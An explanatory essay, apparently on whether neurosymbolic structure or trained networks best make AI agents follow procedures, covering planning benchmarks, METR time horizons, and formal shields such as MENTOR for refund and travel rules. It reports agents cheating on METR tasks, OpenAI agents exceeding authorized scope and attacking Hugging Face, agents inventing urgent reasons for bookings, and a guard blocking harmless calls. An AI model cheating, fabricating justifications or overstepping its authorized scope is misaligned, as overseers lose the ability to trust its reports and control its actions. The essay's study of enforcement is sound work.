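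In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus welcomed the study as confirmation that networks break down as the puzzle grows. He concedes that the hybrid is purpose-built and that a general system would have to work out for itself what structure a new task requires. Tufts University's *New AI Models Could Slash Energy Use While Dramatically Improving Performance* gives 34 per cent as the score of "standard" models of this type, but the figure comes from the better of two versions of one model. Other groups are applying the approach to less artificial tasks. In *Towards Neuro-Symbolic Procedural Reasoning for Long-Horizon Vision-Language-Action Manipulation*, Chavan, Shi and colleagues (2026) add explicit task graphs and a memory of completed steps to networks that control robots as they clear workspaces and handle surgical instruments.

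### Is Claude Code a neurosymbolic system?

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus argues that Claude Code, one of the most successful agents, rests on symbolic AI. This would matter because Claude Code is a commercial product with millions of dollars of engineering behind it, and the experiments above are small by comparison. After its source code leaked, Marcus drew attention to print.ts, a 3,167-line file he describes as the program's kernel. The file consists largely of if-then conditions, with 486 branch points nested up to 12 levels deep, inside a deterministic loop. He writes that the founders of symbolic AI would have recognized it at once. He concludes that Anthropic turned to classical techniques because a language model alone was too erratic, and that Claude Code owes its quality to being neurosymbolic rather than to scale.

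Marcus is right to call Claude Code neurosymbolic under one respectable definition, because it fits Kautz's category of symbolic programs that call a neural network as a subroutine. He applies the label just as broadly elsewhere, to AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and to any language model that runs code.

But this definition would cover almost any software with a model in it, including the simplest agent loop. A reader commenting in support of Marcus's post recalled that simple string matching screened the output of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and concluded that generative AI has had symbolic logic around it almost from the start. If so, the label cannot explain why Claude Code is better than its predecessors, since they also had symbolic logic around them.

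A count of branch points does not establish Marcus's claim either. Any large program has hundreds of conditions, and many of them format text, handle errors or read settings. Conditions support the claim only if they help to choose, check or record the steps of a task. A hook that blocks a forbidden command does this, but a developer who installs no hooks and writes the procedure in an instruction file relies on the network to follow it, regardless of how long print.ts is.

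Marcus's causal claim needs a controlled comparison. Wen and colleagues and Hsiao and colleagues could attribute a gain to the structure around the network because they varied that structure and kept the network fixed. The equivalent here would be to run one Claude model in a minimal loop and in the full harness, and then an older Claude model in the full harness. Marcus reports no such comparison. In his post on the Tufts study, he singles out "version 4.6" of Claude Code as impressive, but 4.6 appears to be the version number of the neural network.

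## The case for leaving the procedure to a trained network

If Claude Code improved mainly because its network did, the hand-written structure around a network should matter less with each new model. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) gives a general reason to expect this. He argues that over 70 years of AI research, methods built on human knowledge kept losing to methods that used more computation.

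### The bitter lesson

Sutton's argument starts from the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers who treat their computing power as fixed can improve a system only by adding what people know about the problem. This is satisfying and helps at first. But over a period slightly longer than a typical research project, far more computing power becomes available, and a simpler method that can use it overtakes the carefully built one. Sutton names search (trying out many possibilities) and learning as two methods that seem to benefit from more computation without limit. He adds that built-in knowledge can complicate a system in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

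Sutton gives four examples. In chess, massive search outperformed methods built on human understanding of the game, and it beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. The same happened in Go about 20 years later, where programs also learned by playing themselves. In speech recognition, statistical models beat programs built on knowledge of phonemes and the human vocal tract, and neural networks later extended the trend. In computer vision, neural networks replaced methods that looked for edges and other features chosen by people. Sutton concludes that we should want agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered".

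In 2025 he told the journalist behind the Scientific American article that the lesson still applies, and that "adding a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake." The article also reports that Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, has called neurosymbolic approaches "incompatible" with neural-network learning. A likely reason is that a network learns through many small adjustments to its weights, and a rule that is either satisfied or broken doesn't show which small adjustment would help. Some designs avoid this problem, such as logic tensor networks, which give each statement a truth value anywhere from 0 to 1. LeCun's objection also doesn't apply to a program that checks a finished network's actions, since nobody needs to train that program.

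Sutton argues against building in human knowledge of how to solve a problem, though he is often read as attacking symbols. The chess programs he praises searched an explicit tree of positions and contained handwritten rules of chess, but they did without much of the human advice on how to win. The shop's rules R1 to R3 resemble the rules of chess, because the shop sets them and an agent could not learn them from experience with customers. The Minecraft goal graph and the handwritten travel hierarchies are closer to advice on how to win. The bitter lesson is a serious challenge to such structures, especially because researchers tested them on models that are now old.

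### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Hand-written rules have failed commercially before. In the 1970s and 1980s, companies and universities built expert systems, programs that applied hundreds or thousands of if-then rules obtained from specialists. Getting the rules was harder than writing the software that applied them. An engineer had to interview a doctor or a technician, turn the answers into code, run the program on real cases, show the specialist its mistakes and start again. Specialists often could not explain how they reached a judgment, and a new rule could interfere with existing ones. Researchers called this difficulty the knowledge acquisition bottleneck.

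The most ambitious attempt to get through it was Cyc, which Doug Lenat started in 1984 and which now holds more than 25 million axioms. In an example from Scientific American, Cyc can infer that seeing your child would make you smile, because it has been told that people love their children and that seeing someone you love makes you smile. But some people do not love their children, and seeing a loved one in a hospital bed makes few people smile. Each exception needs another rule, which has exceptions too. Leslie Kaelbling, a roboticist at MIT who is happy to use symbols where they help, thinks that turning common sense into mathematics was "almost surely a bad idea".

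Much skilled work is like this. Suppose a customer of the shop writes "forget it, keep the money" halfway through a return. An experienced employee can usually tell whether the customer has withdrawn the request or is angry and still wants the refund. No policy document explains how to tell, and the employee probably could not either. A network can learn the distinction from many conversations without anyone stating it. R5, the rule about hardship, depends almost entirely on this kind of knowledge.

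Learning from examples is limited by the supply of examples. Jiayuan Mao, a researcher who combines networks with symbolic reasoning, told the magazine that a pure network needs 700,000 training examples to reach 99 per cent accuracy on questions about how objects in a scene relate to one another. Her combined system needs a tenth as many, and it still reaches 92 per cent with a hundredth. Sutton grants in his essay that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term. His answer works well where data keeps getting cheaper, but less well for a hospital procedure that staff use twice a year, because it produces few examples.

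### Whether networks can plan

Until recently, people who favoured symbolic methods could also point out that language models were bad at planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022) argued that everyday planning questions were a poor test, because a model might recall the answer from its training text. It instead used formal problems of the kinds set in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning software, and even the best models of the time performed poorly.

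Each of these problems consists of a domain file, which defines the possible actions and their preconditions and effects, and a task file, which gives the starting situation and the goal. In a delivery domain, for instance, a truck can drive only between connected cities, and the goal might be to get a package from Paris to London. A program can check any proposed plan the same way the LLM-Modulo verifier does.

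Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) ran a much harder test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* and have since extended it to newer models. They generated 45 new tasks in each of eight competition domains to reduce the chance that a model had seen them in training. PlanBench's block-stacking tasks have at most five blocks and shortest plans of at most 16 steps, whereas the new ones have up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The models had no tools and had to write out each plan in full. The table shows how many of the 360 tasks each system solved.

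| System | Ordinary names | Disguised names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (a standard symbolic planner) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a 2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

For the right-hand column, Corrêa and colleagues replaced the name of every action, object and relation with a random string. The problem keeps the same structure, so a symbolic planner performs as before. A language model can no longer use the associations of words like "truck" and "package", and has to work from the stated preconditions and effects. The drop in its performance therefore indicates how much it relied on familiar words. This matters for procedures because companies use ordinary words in unusual ways. If a shop's policy defines "refund" as store credit, an agent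 has to follow that definition. Words with misleading everyday meanings would be a harder test than random strings, which only remove helpful hints.

The drop has shrunk from 41 per cent for DeepSeek-R1 to 26 per cent for GPT-5 and 6 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini's small drop does not seem to be explained by its recognizing the disguised domains. Its reasoning text shows that it regularly recognized four of the eight from their structure alone, identifying the puzzle game Sokoban, for example, from the pattern of pushing things around a grid. But it lost seven tasks in total across those four domains and seven across the four it never recognized.

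Weaker models still depend heavily on names. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 block-stacking problems with progressively more names replaced. Its success rate fell from 67.5 per cent with ordinary names to 40 per cent when all were replaced. The model never declined to answer but produced more plans with malformed or impossible actions, so a user without a checker would have had no warning.

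### How a network might be doing it

A team at Google DeepMind looked at whether a network can find the shortest plan as well as a valid one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, gave Gemini 3 Pro block problems in which the goal is to build a single tower from $n$ target blocks buried in different stacks. Moving a block takes two actions, one to lift it and one to put it down. If $d_b$ blocks lie on top of target $b$, the shortest plan has

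$$\sum_b 2d_b + 2(n-1)$$

actions, because every covering block has to go to the table and every target except the bottom one has to move onto the tower. In one example, seven blocks cover one target and three cover the other, which gives 14 + 6 + 2 = 22 actions.

The model used about 47 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning for each action in the shortest plan, regardless of the plan's length, or roughly 1,000 tokens for the 22-action example. Bohnet and colleagues take this steady ratio as evidence that the model works through the moves one at a time in its reasoning text. Summaries of that text support this interpretation, since they list the blocks above each target in order. The model also solved large versions of the problem described as an abstract graph, in wording that didn't suggest blocks or towers, although it began to fail earlier. If Bohnet and colleagues are right, the neural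 side has the evidence it needs that training can teach a network to carry out a procedure it was never given as a program.

Their abstract's claim that language models have "near-perfect precision" overstates the result, though. As the number of target blocks rose from 4 to 220, Gemini 3 Pro solved only about 58 per cent of the problems, and only 21 per cent with a shortest plan. When two targets shared a stack, the share of shortest plans fell to 10 per cent. The symbolic planner that guarantees shortest plans solved none of the problems, but it had only 60 seconds for each. Since a one-line formula gives the length of the shortest plan, a short program written for these problems could solve all the standard ones.

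The comparison in Corrêa and colleagues' study also depends on the computing resources each system used. Their planners ran on one processor core with 8 GiB of memory and a 30-minute limit, while the language models needed clusters of specialized chips and far more energy. Results varied by domain too. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 44 of 45 tasks in a sandwich-making domain, where the best planner solved 31. In a planetary rover domain, it solved only 16, while LAMA solved 34.

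Even so, networks can now plan, though they fail differently from symbolic planners. A symbolic planner that runs out of time returns nothing, while a language model can return a plan that looks fine but contains an illegal step. Corrêa and colleagues could discard such plans only because they had a symbolic checker.

### The length of tasks that agents complete

Unlike planning puzzles, most work does not come with complete rules. The best-known measure of progress on more realistic tasks comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50 per cent time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks at which the agent should succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily run for two hours. The tasks are mostly in software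 engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If $t$ is the human time for a task and $h$ is the 50 per cent horizon, the curve has the form

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives the horizon for any other level of reliability. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which relays METR's data file as of October 2026, lists these values, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets.

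| Model | 50 per cent horizon | 80 per cent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

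METR currently estimates that the 50 per cent time horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. That growth did not come from a hand-written theory of software engineering, and it is probably the best evidence that Sutton's lesson still holds.

A shop cares more about reliability than about the longest task an agent can sometimes finish, and the 80 per cent horizon is roughly four to ten times shorter than the 50 per cent horizon. The threshold can also change the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 is well ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro at 50 per cent and slightly behind at 80 per cent, though the intervals overlap. METR does not publish a 99 per cent horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and the result would depend too much on a few faulty ones. Extending the fitted curves to 99 per cent gives about 20 seconds for Claude Opus 4.6 and between three and four minutes for Mythos Preview.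 Nobody should take those numbers literally, but they show that a 12-hour horizon at 50 per cent is of little use to a company that needs 99 refunds in 100 to be right.

Proponents of neural agents can reasonably answer that failures are not spread evenly across tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. A company that gives an agent one well-tested kind of task might get much better reliability than the average curve suggests. But METR normally runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90 per cent chance of success would succeed all six times more than half the time.

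Later figures are harder to trust. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its existing tasks. Metavert reports that only five of the 228 tasks took people that long, which explains why the interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Cheating is another problem. METR reviewed successful runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16 per cent of them illegitimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considers none of the three figures robust.

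METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the doubling time is 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays a report in The Information. Progress on work that calls for judgment looks slower. METR asked models to design new evaluations for AI systems, and its staff found none of them useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

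A learned procedure has most to offer on tasks that need judgment, because hand-written rules are weakest there. But training works best where a program can check the answer, which is a problem for the neural position. Work inside companies may be even messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR-based forecasts with data that OpenAI released on its own research tasks. Between June and October, the length of the tasks that models could complete with 80 per cent success grew far more slowly than the forecasts implied.

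### One network with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles with unexplained rules. An agent has to find out what its moves do and what the goal is by acting, which is close to the kind of discovery Sutton had in mind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the model of the same name, reports a score of 99.9 per cent. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that Astra got that score with a specialized harness called the Provider Adapter. It scored 62.7 per cent with the benchmark's neutral Standard harness.

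The network was the same both times, so the software around it accounts for 37 percentage points. That supports part of Marcus's view of Claude Code, since ordinary software can evidently make a large difference. But it is not evidence that explicit rules or plans made the difference. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, describes the adapter as using context-management features that OpenAI designed. Such features affect which parts of a long history the network can still use. Software that only manages context does not supply a puzzle's rules, or check or choose an agent's steps. A test of whether symbols help would keep the context management fixed and add or remove an explicit record of the rules discovered so far.

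The lower score is also impressive. The robot planner that beat π0 at the Tower of Hanoi started from transitions that a person had labelled, whereas Astra solved most of these puzzles without such help. But neither score measures whether an agent obeys rules, because the puzzle software makes forbidden moves impossible, though an agent can still waste moves. The foundation warns that closed, deterministic puzzles do not capture the open-ended complexity of the real world.

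### Compiling a planner into a network

Symbols can also help train a network that then runs without them. In *NeSyPr*, Choi, Kim and Woo (2025) built such a system for robots and other devices that have too little time or computing power to run a planner. They took the idea from ACT, a psychological theory in which practice turns facts a person consults into skills they perform automatically. An experienced driver, for example, no longer recites the steps for changing gear.

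1. A symbolic planner solves a small set of training problems, such as 29 tasks in a simplified version of Minecraft.
2. A small language model learns to reproduce the plans from a symbolic description of the situation and the goal. Extra memory modules in its layers hold a summary of the situation as lists of numbers.
3. The software cuts each list into chunks and replaces every chunk $e$ with the nearest entry in a learned table called the procedure-book, $$c^* = \arg\min_{c_j} \lVert e - c_j \rVert.$$ The chosen entries feed back into the network's computation. Because the table is limited in size, the network has to build many different plans from the same reusable pieces.
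4. In use, the agent has no planner. It stores the combinations of entries that led to success separately from those that led to failure. For each possible next token $x$, the network calculates one probability with the help of the successes, $p^+$, and another with the help of the failures, $p^-$. It favours tokens with a high value of $$\log p^+(x) - \log p^-(x).$$

The weights stay fixed after training, so the agent adapts only through what it stores.

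On 389 new tasks in the Minecraft domain, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of NeSyPr succeeded 65.2 per cent of the time, compared with 53.3 per cent for the best alternative. Removing the procedure-book lowered its score to 47.9 per cent. On unfamiliar household tasks in ALFWorld, NeSyPr scored 59.7 per cent against 49.1 per cent. In a separate comparison, a small NeSyPr model reached 73.2 per cent and took 1.2 seconds per plan, while a 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 reached 26.5 per cent and took three and a half minutes. Choi and colleagues describe this as a "46.7% higher" success rate, meaning percentage points. GPT-4.1 with a library of reasoning templates scored highest in that comparison, at 92.1 per cent, and took 22 seconds.

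NeSyPr also compared well with the kind of planner that trained it. On problems that took the planner more than 10 seconds, NeSyPr solved about half within a five-second limit, while the planner needed up to 22 seconds to solve as many. When information about the situation was missing, the planner failed but the network kept going, which would be valuable in a robot.

The drawback is that nobody can check the compiled procedure by reading it. If the domain description is correct, every plan the planner returns is valid, and a person can trace each step to the preconditions that allowed it. The network reproduced that behaviour perfectly on its training problems but failed on about a third of the new Minecraft tasks. Choi and colleagues show that similar tasks use similar entries in the procedure-book, but we can't tell from this what any entry means or whether some combination of entries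 would skip a required step. Changing one rule would require generating new plans and retraining the network. Because an agent keeps storing successes and failures during use, it may also behave differently in its third month than it did in testing.

Some of this loss is avoidable. NeSyPr receives its situation and goal in symbolic form, so a program could simulate each finished plan before the agent acts on it. Checking a plan takes far less time than finding one, so the agent would keep most of its speed, though it would no longer be purely neural when it runs.

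### Success and adherence

The main objection to this case is that most of these numbers measure whether an agent reached its goal, not how, so the agent that refunded the jacket would have passed. METR's cheating runs are a more serious example. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon was more than 20 times longer when forbidden routes counted as successes, as they would in an ordinary score.

The objection applies only partly to planning results. The checker that Corrêa and colleagues used rejects a plan if a single action violates a precondition, and R1 is easy to write as a precondition. Frontier models have produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, so they can follow exact rules over long sequences without error. But in those tests the rules were complete, only the planned actions changed the situation, and no customer was arguing for an exception. How often agents break rules in less tidy conditions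 has to be measured directly.

Supporters of learned procedures reply that developers can train for adherence as well as success, and OpenAI reports an encouraging example. After its agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model with a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Developers can also train a network on a formal score of how well its traces follow the rules.

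The OpenAI result comes from the company's own test, which was designed with one incident in mind, and the improvement may not carry over from one model to the next. Live Science notes that OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was released in November and answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly in all five attempts on a benchmark about spreadsheets and reports, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). That figure measures correct answers, not compliance, but it shows that consistency is still hard for a leading model.

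A score of zero violations also does not prove that an agent always follows the rules. If an agent breaks a rule in a fraction $q$ of cases, the chance of no violations in $n$ independent tests is $(1-q)^n$. To be 95 per cent confident that $q$ is below 1 in 10,000, a tester needs about 30,000 runs without a violation, on cases that resemble the real ones. The tester has to repeat these runs whenever the network or the policy changes. For R3, a few lines of code in the payment system would make most of that testing unnecessary. Nobody can write such code for R5, so a shop that wants reasonable exceptions for hardship has to test the agent's judgment whichever design it chooses.

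## The case for a network that acts within formal rules

The few lines of code that would enforce R3 are a small example of the middle position between symbols and networks. The network chooses every step, and a program checks each step against the exact rules before it takes effect. The network can still handle requests that nobody planned for. The bitter lesson also applies less to this design than to a goal graph, because the program contains the shop's own rules rather than advice on how to reach a goal.

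### Shields in reinforcement learning

The technique comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn a high reward. A reward does not reliably stop the agent from doing something dangerous, especially while it is still learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues proposed putting a program called a shield between the agent and its environment. They compute the shield in advance from safety rules, written in temporal logic, and a simplified model of how the environment behaves.

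A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from at each step, or check the action the agent chooses and correct it only if it is unsafe. Both approaches aim for minimum interference, forbidding an action only if it could lead to a violation. In a self-driving car, for example, the rules might cover red lights and speed limits, while the learned part decides how to reach the destination quickly and smoothly.

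The shield has to look ahead, because a car heading for a cliff must brake while it can still stop in time. Alshiekh and colleagues treat the problem as a game. At each turn, the environment can make any move the model allows, and then the agent acts. A position is safe if the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield blocks every action that would leave the set of safe positions.

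None of this depends on how the agent makes its choices, so the same shield works for a small network or a very large one. That makes shields attractive for language models, whose inner workings nobody can verify. However, the model of the environment has to be conservative, meaning it includes everything the real environment might do. If the model leaves out ice on the road, for example, a car's shield may brake too late.

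### The refund rules as formulas

Linear temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into computer science in 1977, builds formulas from propositions that are true or false at each step of a trace. R1, the rule about verifying identity before opening the order, becomes

$$\neg\,\text{open\_order}\;\;\mathbf{W}\;\;\text{identity\_verified}.$$

The sign ¬ means "not", and **W** is called "weak until". The left side must hold at every step before the right side first holds, or for the whole trace if the right side never holds. So the agent must not open the order until it has verified the customer, or at all if verification never succeeds. The ordinary "until" operator, **U**, would also require verification to happen at some point, so a conversation with a customer who only asked for the opening hours and was never verified would violate the rule.

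R4, the rule about telling the customer the outcome, contains the obligation

$$\mathbf{F}\;\text{outcome\_told}.$$

**F** means "eventually", so the proposition must be true at some step before the trace ends. Another common operator, **G**, means "at every step". A shop could use it to require a message after each refund, rather than just one per case: $\mathbf{G}(\text{refund\_paid} \rightarrow \mathbf{F}\,\text{outcome\_told})$.

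Choosing the right propositions matters as much as choosing the right operators. For example, identity_verified should become true when the verification tool returns success. If it became true as soon as the agent called the tool, a failed check would unlock the order.

### A state machine that checks the agent

Software can convert these formulas into a state machine that stores only the information needed to check the rules, so a program does not have to reread the whole trace at every step. For R1 and R4, that information is whether the agent has verified the customer and whether it has told them the outcome. The table shows how each event changes the state.

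| Current state | Verification succeeds | Agent opens the order | Agent tells the outcome | Agent closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: not verified, not told | B | breaks R1 | C | breaks R4 |
| B: verified, not told | B | B | D | breaks R4 |
| C: not verified, told | D | breaks R1 | C | end |
| D: verified and told | D | D | D | end |

Other actions, such as paying a refund, leave the state unchanged. State C is for customers who fail verification. The agent can tell them the shop cannot help and then close the case.

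In the jacket case, the agent opened the order, paid 80 dollars, told the customer and closed the case. The machine starts in A, and the first action breaks R1. A program that reads the log afterwards can only report the breach. A shield checks the call before it runs and blocks it, so the machine stays in A and the agent can still verify the customer and try again.

In a correct run, the agent verifies the customer and the machine moves to B, where it stays while the agent opens the order and pays the refund. When the agent tells the customer the outcome, the machine moves to D, where the agent may close the case. The agent can also ask questions, apologize or look up a delivery date along the way, because the machine restricts only the actions that the rules mention.

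*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) describes Agent-C, a system for language models that works on this principle. It adds each proposed call to the trace so far and tests whether the longer trace would still comply with the rules. In one example, the model generates a call that requires earlier authentication, and Agent-C detects that this step is missing.

R4 is harder to enforce than R1. Suppose the agent verifies the customer, opens the order, pays the refund and then does nothing more. The machine is in B, and no step has broken R4, because the agent could still send the message next. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) explains the difference in terms of bad prefixes. A bad prefix is the beginning of a trace that no continuation can put right, such as opening the order without verification. An "eventually" formula has no bad prefix while the run continues, so a program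 can detect a breach only when the run ends.

The table avoids the problem by making the end of the run an action that the shield can block. R4 then has the same form as R1:

$$\neg\,\text{close\_case}\;\;\mathbf{W}\;\;\text{outcome\_told}.$$

Even so, an agent that stays in B forever never breaks the formula, so the shop still needs a deadline after which a person takes over.

### Amounts and dates

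The state machine cannot practically handle R3, the limit on total refunds, because it would need a separate state for every possible remaining balance. An 80-dollar order counted in cents would need 8,001 states, and no finite machine could cover orders of every price. R2 has a similar problem, because determining whether "the order is under 30 days old" is true requires comparing two dates.

So a shield also needs constraints on the values in a call, which can refer to values from earlier in the trace. If the customer paid 80 dollars and has already received 50, a new refund of $a$ dollars must satisfy

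$$a > 0 \quad\text{and}\quad 50 + a \le 80,$$

and R2 adds that today's date minus the order date must be less than 30 days.

Simple arithmetic is enough to reject a proposed refund of 50 dollars. A constraint solver can also search for values that satisfy all the constraints. SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solvers do this for formulas about numbers, text and other kinds of data. Here, a solver could find that the agent may refund up to 30 dollars. The designer has to set the solver to find the largest permitted amount, because a solver that only has to find a permitted amount might return one cent. If the order is 34 days old, the solver can establish that no amount is permitted, so the agent need not try smaller refunds.

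### How MENTOR checks and guides an agent

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) combines temporal rules, value constraints and a game in a shield for language-model agents. A language model first translates a company's manual into formal rules, which the shield uses for every task. In the main example, an agent books a business trip. The manual requires the agent to check the distance before booking and forbids flights of less than 500 km. It allows business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat is available. Without a shield, agents often invented an urgent reason or never booked anything.

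MENTOR applies such rules separately to each route, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago does not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. A shop would need to separate customers in the same way, or an agent could verify one customer and open another's order.

In each round of the game, the agent chooses a call and the environment determines the result, such as whether a booking succeeds or fails. Software computes in advance which calls are unsafe and which are progressing at each position. An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later breach unavoidable. A progressing call brings the agent closer to fulfilling an open duty, such as booking the trip. Many calls are neither, and the agent may make them freely, although MENTOR reminds it of its open duties.

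A refund agent also needs to look ahead. Suppose the shop adds two rules for damaged goods. The agent must obtain a photo before it closes the case, and it may not ask for photos after it has issued a return label. Issuing the label without a photo doesn't immediately break either rule, but the agent can then no longer close the case without breaking one. The game marks issuing the label as unsafe until the agent has the photo. A program that tests each rule separately, as AgentLTL does, would let the agent issue the label without the photo.

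When the agent proposes a call, MENTOR proceeds as follows.

1. It finds the current position in the game from the earlier calls and their results. A second language model, the labeller, converts any free-text result into one of a few fixed labels, such as "500 km or more".
2. It looks up whether the call is unsafe or progressing at that position.
3. It checks the call's inputs against the value constraints. If they fail, the Z3 solver looks for inputs that would pass.
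4. It runs the call or blocks it, and may advise the agent what to do next.

MENTOR can give the agent its advice as text. If an agent tries to book a train before checking the distance, MENTOR returns the sentence of the manual that forbids it, followed by the exact distance check to run. If the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR suggests the same booking in economy. An agent told only that an urgent reason is missing has an incentive to make one up.

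MENTOR can also intervene while the model is writing the call. A language model writes one token at a time and draws each from a list of probabilities. If $p(x)$ is the probability of token $x$, MENTOR changes it to

$$\tilde{p}(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ can lead only to unsafe calls,}\\ p(x) + \eta\, b_x & \text{if } x \text{ continues a progressing call,}\\ p(x) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

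and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The constant $\eta$ was 0.5 in the tests. The counter $b_x$ starts at 1 and rises every time the agent fails to make the progressing call, so the pressure on the agent grows. The names book_flight and book_train begin the same way, so if only the train is unsafe, MENTOR has to wait until the two names differ before it masks anything. It still checks the finished call, because it masks each input separately and two acceptable inputs can form a forbidden combination. Token masking also requires access to the model's probabilities, which in practice usually means an open model.

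In a simulated clinic, the small model Llama 3.1 8B had to treat a patient with low magnesium, and the rules required it to check the food inventory first. It tried to give the patient milk without checking. The text version of MENTOR blocked the call and suggested checking the inventory, but the model tried to give milk again instead, and the patient went untreated. With token masking, the model could not write the forbidden call. It checked the inventory, found cheese and gave it to the patient.

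### MENTOR's test results

Anand and colleagues tested MENTOR mainly on MANTRA, a benchmark of 191 tasks in four domains, including versions of the retail and airline tasks from τ²-bench. They compared it with three other guards. AgentSpec enforces fixed rules, Progent has a language model write and update permissions as the agent works, and DynaGuard uses a specialized language model as a judge. A run succeeds if its trace passes the benchmark's compliance checks, which cover both required and forbidden steps, so the success rate measures completion as well as compliance. The table gives the percentage success rate on a single attempt, averaged over four open models.

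| Guard | Operations | Clinic | Retail | Airline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 51 | 31 | 45 |
| AgentSpec | 65 | 48 | 39 | 51 |
| Progent | 58 | 48 | 34 | 46 |
| DynaGuard | 36 | 48 | 26 | 36 |
| MENTOR, text | 76 | 72 | 48 | 65 |
| MENTOR, token masking | 69 | 70 | 49 | 63 |

MENTOR's text version adds between 16 and 21 points in each domain. The other guards add much less, and DynaGuard makes agents worse on average in every domain. Their failures help explain why. On one business-class task, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs but did not suggest an alternative, and in five runs the agent never booked a flight. Preventing a violation is not enough if the agent cannot work out what to do instead. Progent checked only that the travel class was one of the existing classes, so it allowed business class. In an airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including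 harmless lookups, because it wrongly required the agent to ask the customer for confirmation first.

The shield also improved results on repeated attempts. With it, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini completed in all five attempts rose from 62 to 77 per cent in operations, from 21 to 40 per cent in retail, and from 34 to 61 per cent in the airline domain. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained between 3 and 14 percentage points.

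The same four researchers created both MENTOR and MANTRA, so results on other benchmarks are stronger evidence. On AgentOrca's banking tasks, MENTOR raised Llama 3.1's five-attempt score from 0 to 76 per cent, but raised the stronger Qwen3.6's only from 82 to 90. Anand and colleagues found that the SOP-Bench benchmark ignored the inputs to tool calls in its scoring. In 68 per cent of the patient registrations scored as successful for an unshielded Qwen3, the agent had entered values that contradicted its own lookups. With the text version of MENTOR, no successful run had this fault.

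They claim in their abstract that the shield lifts small open models above unshielded proprietary ones. On single attempts, this is true of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 in all four MANTRA domains, but not of Llama 3.1. The proprietary models, GPT-5.4 mini and Haiku 4.5, were also small, so the test does not show how much a frontier model would gain. The baselines vary as well. Unshielded Gemma 4 succeeded in all five attempts on 23 per cent of the clinic tasks in the main results and on 42 per cent in a later comparison on the same tasks, a difference as large as many of the gains from the shield.

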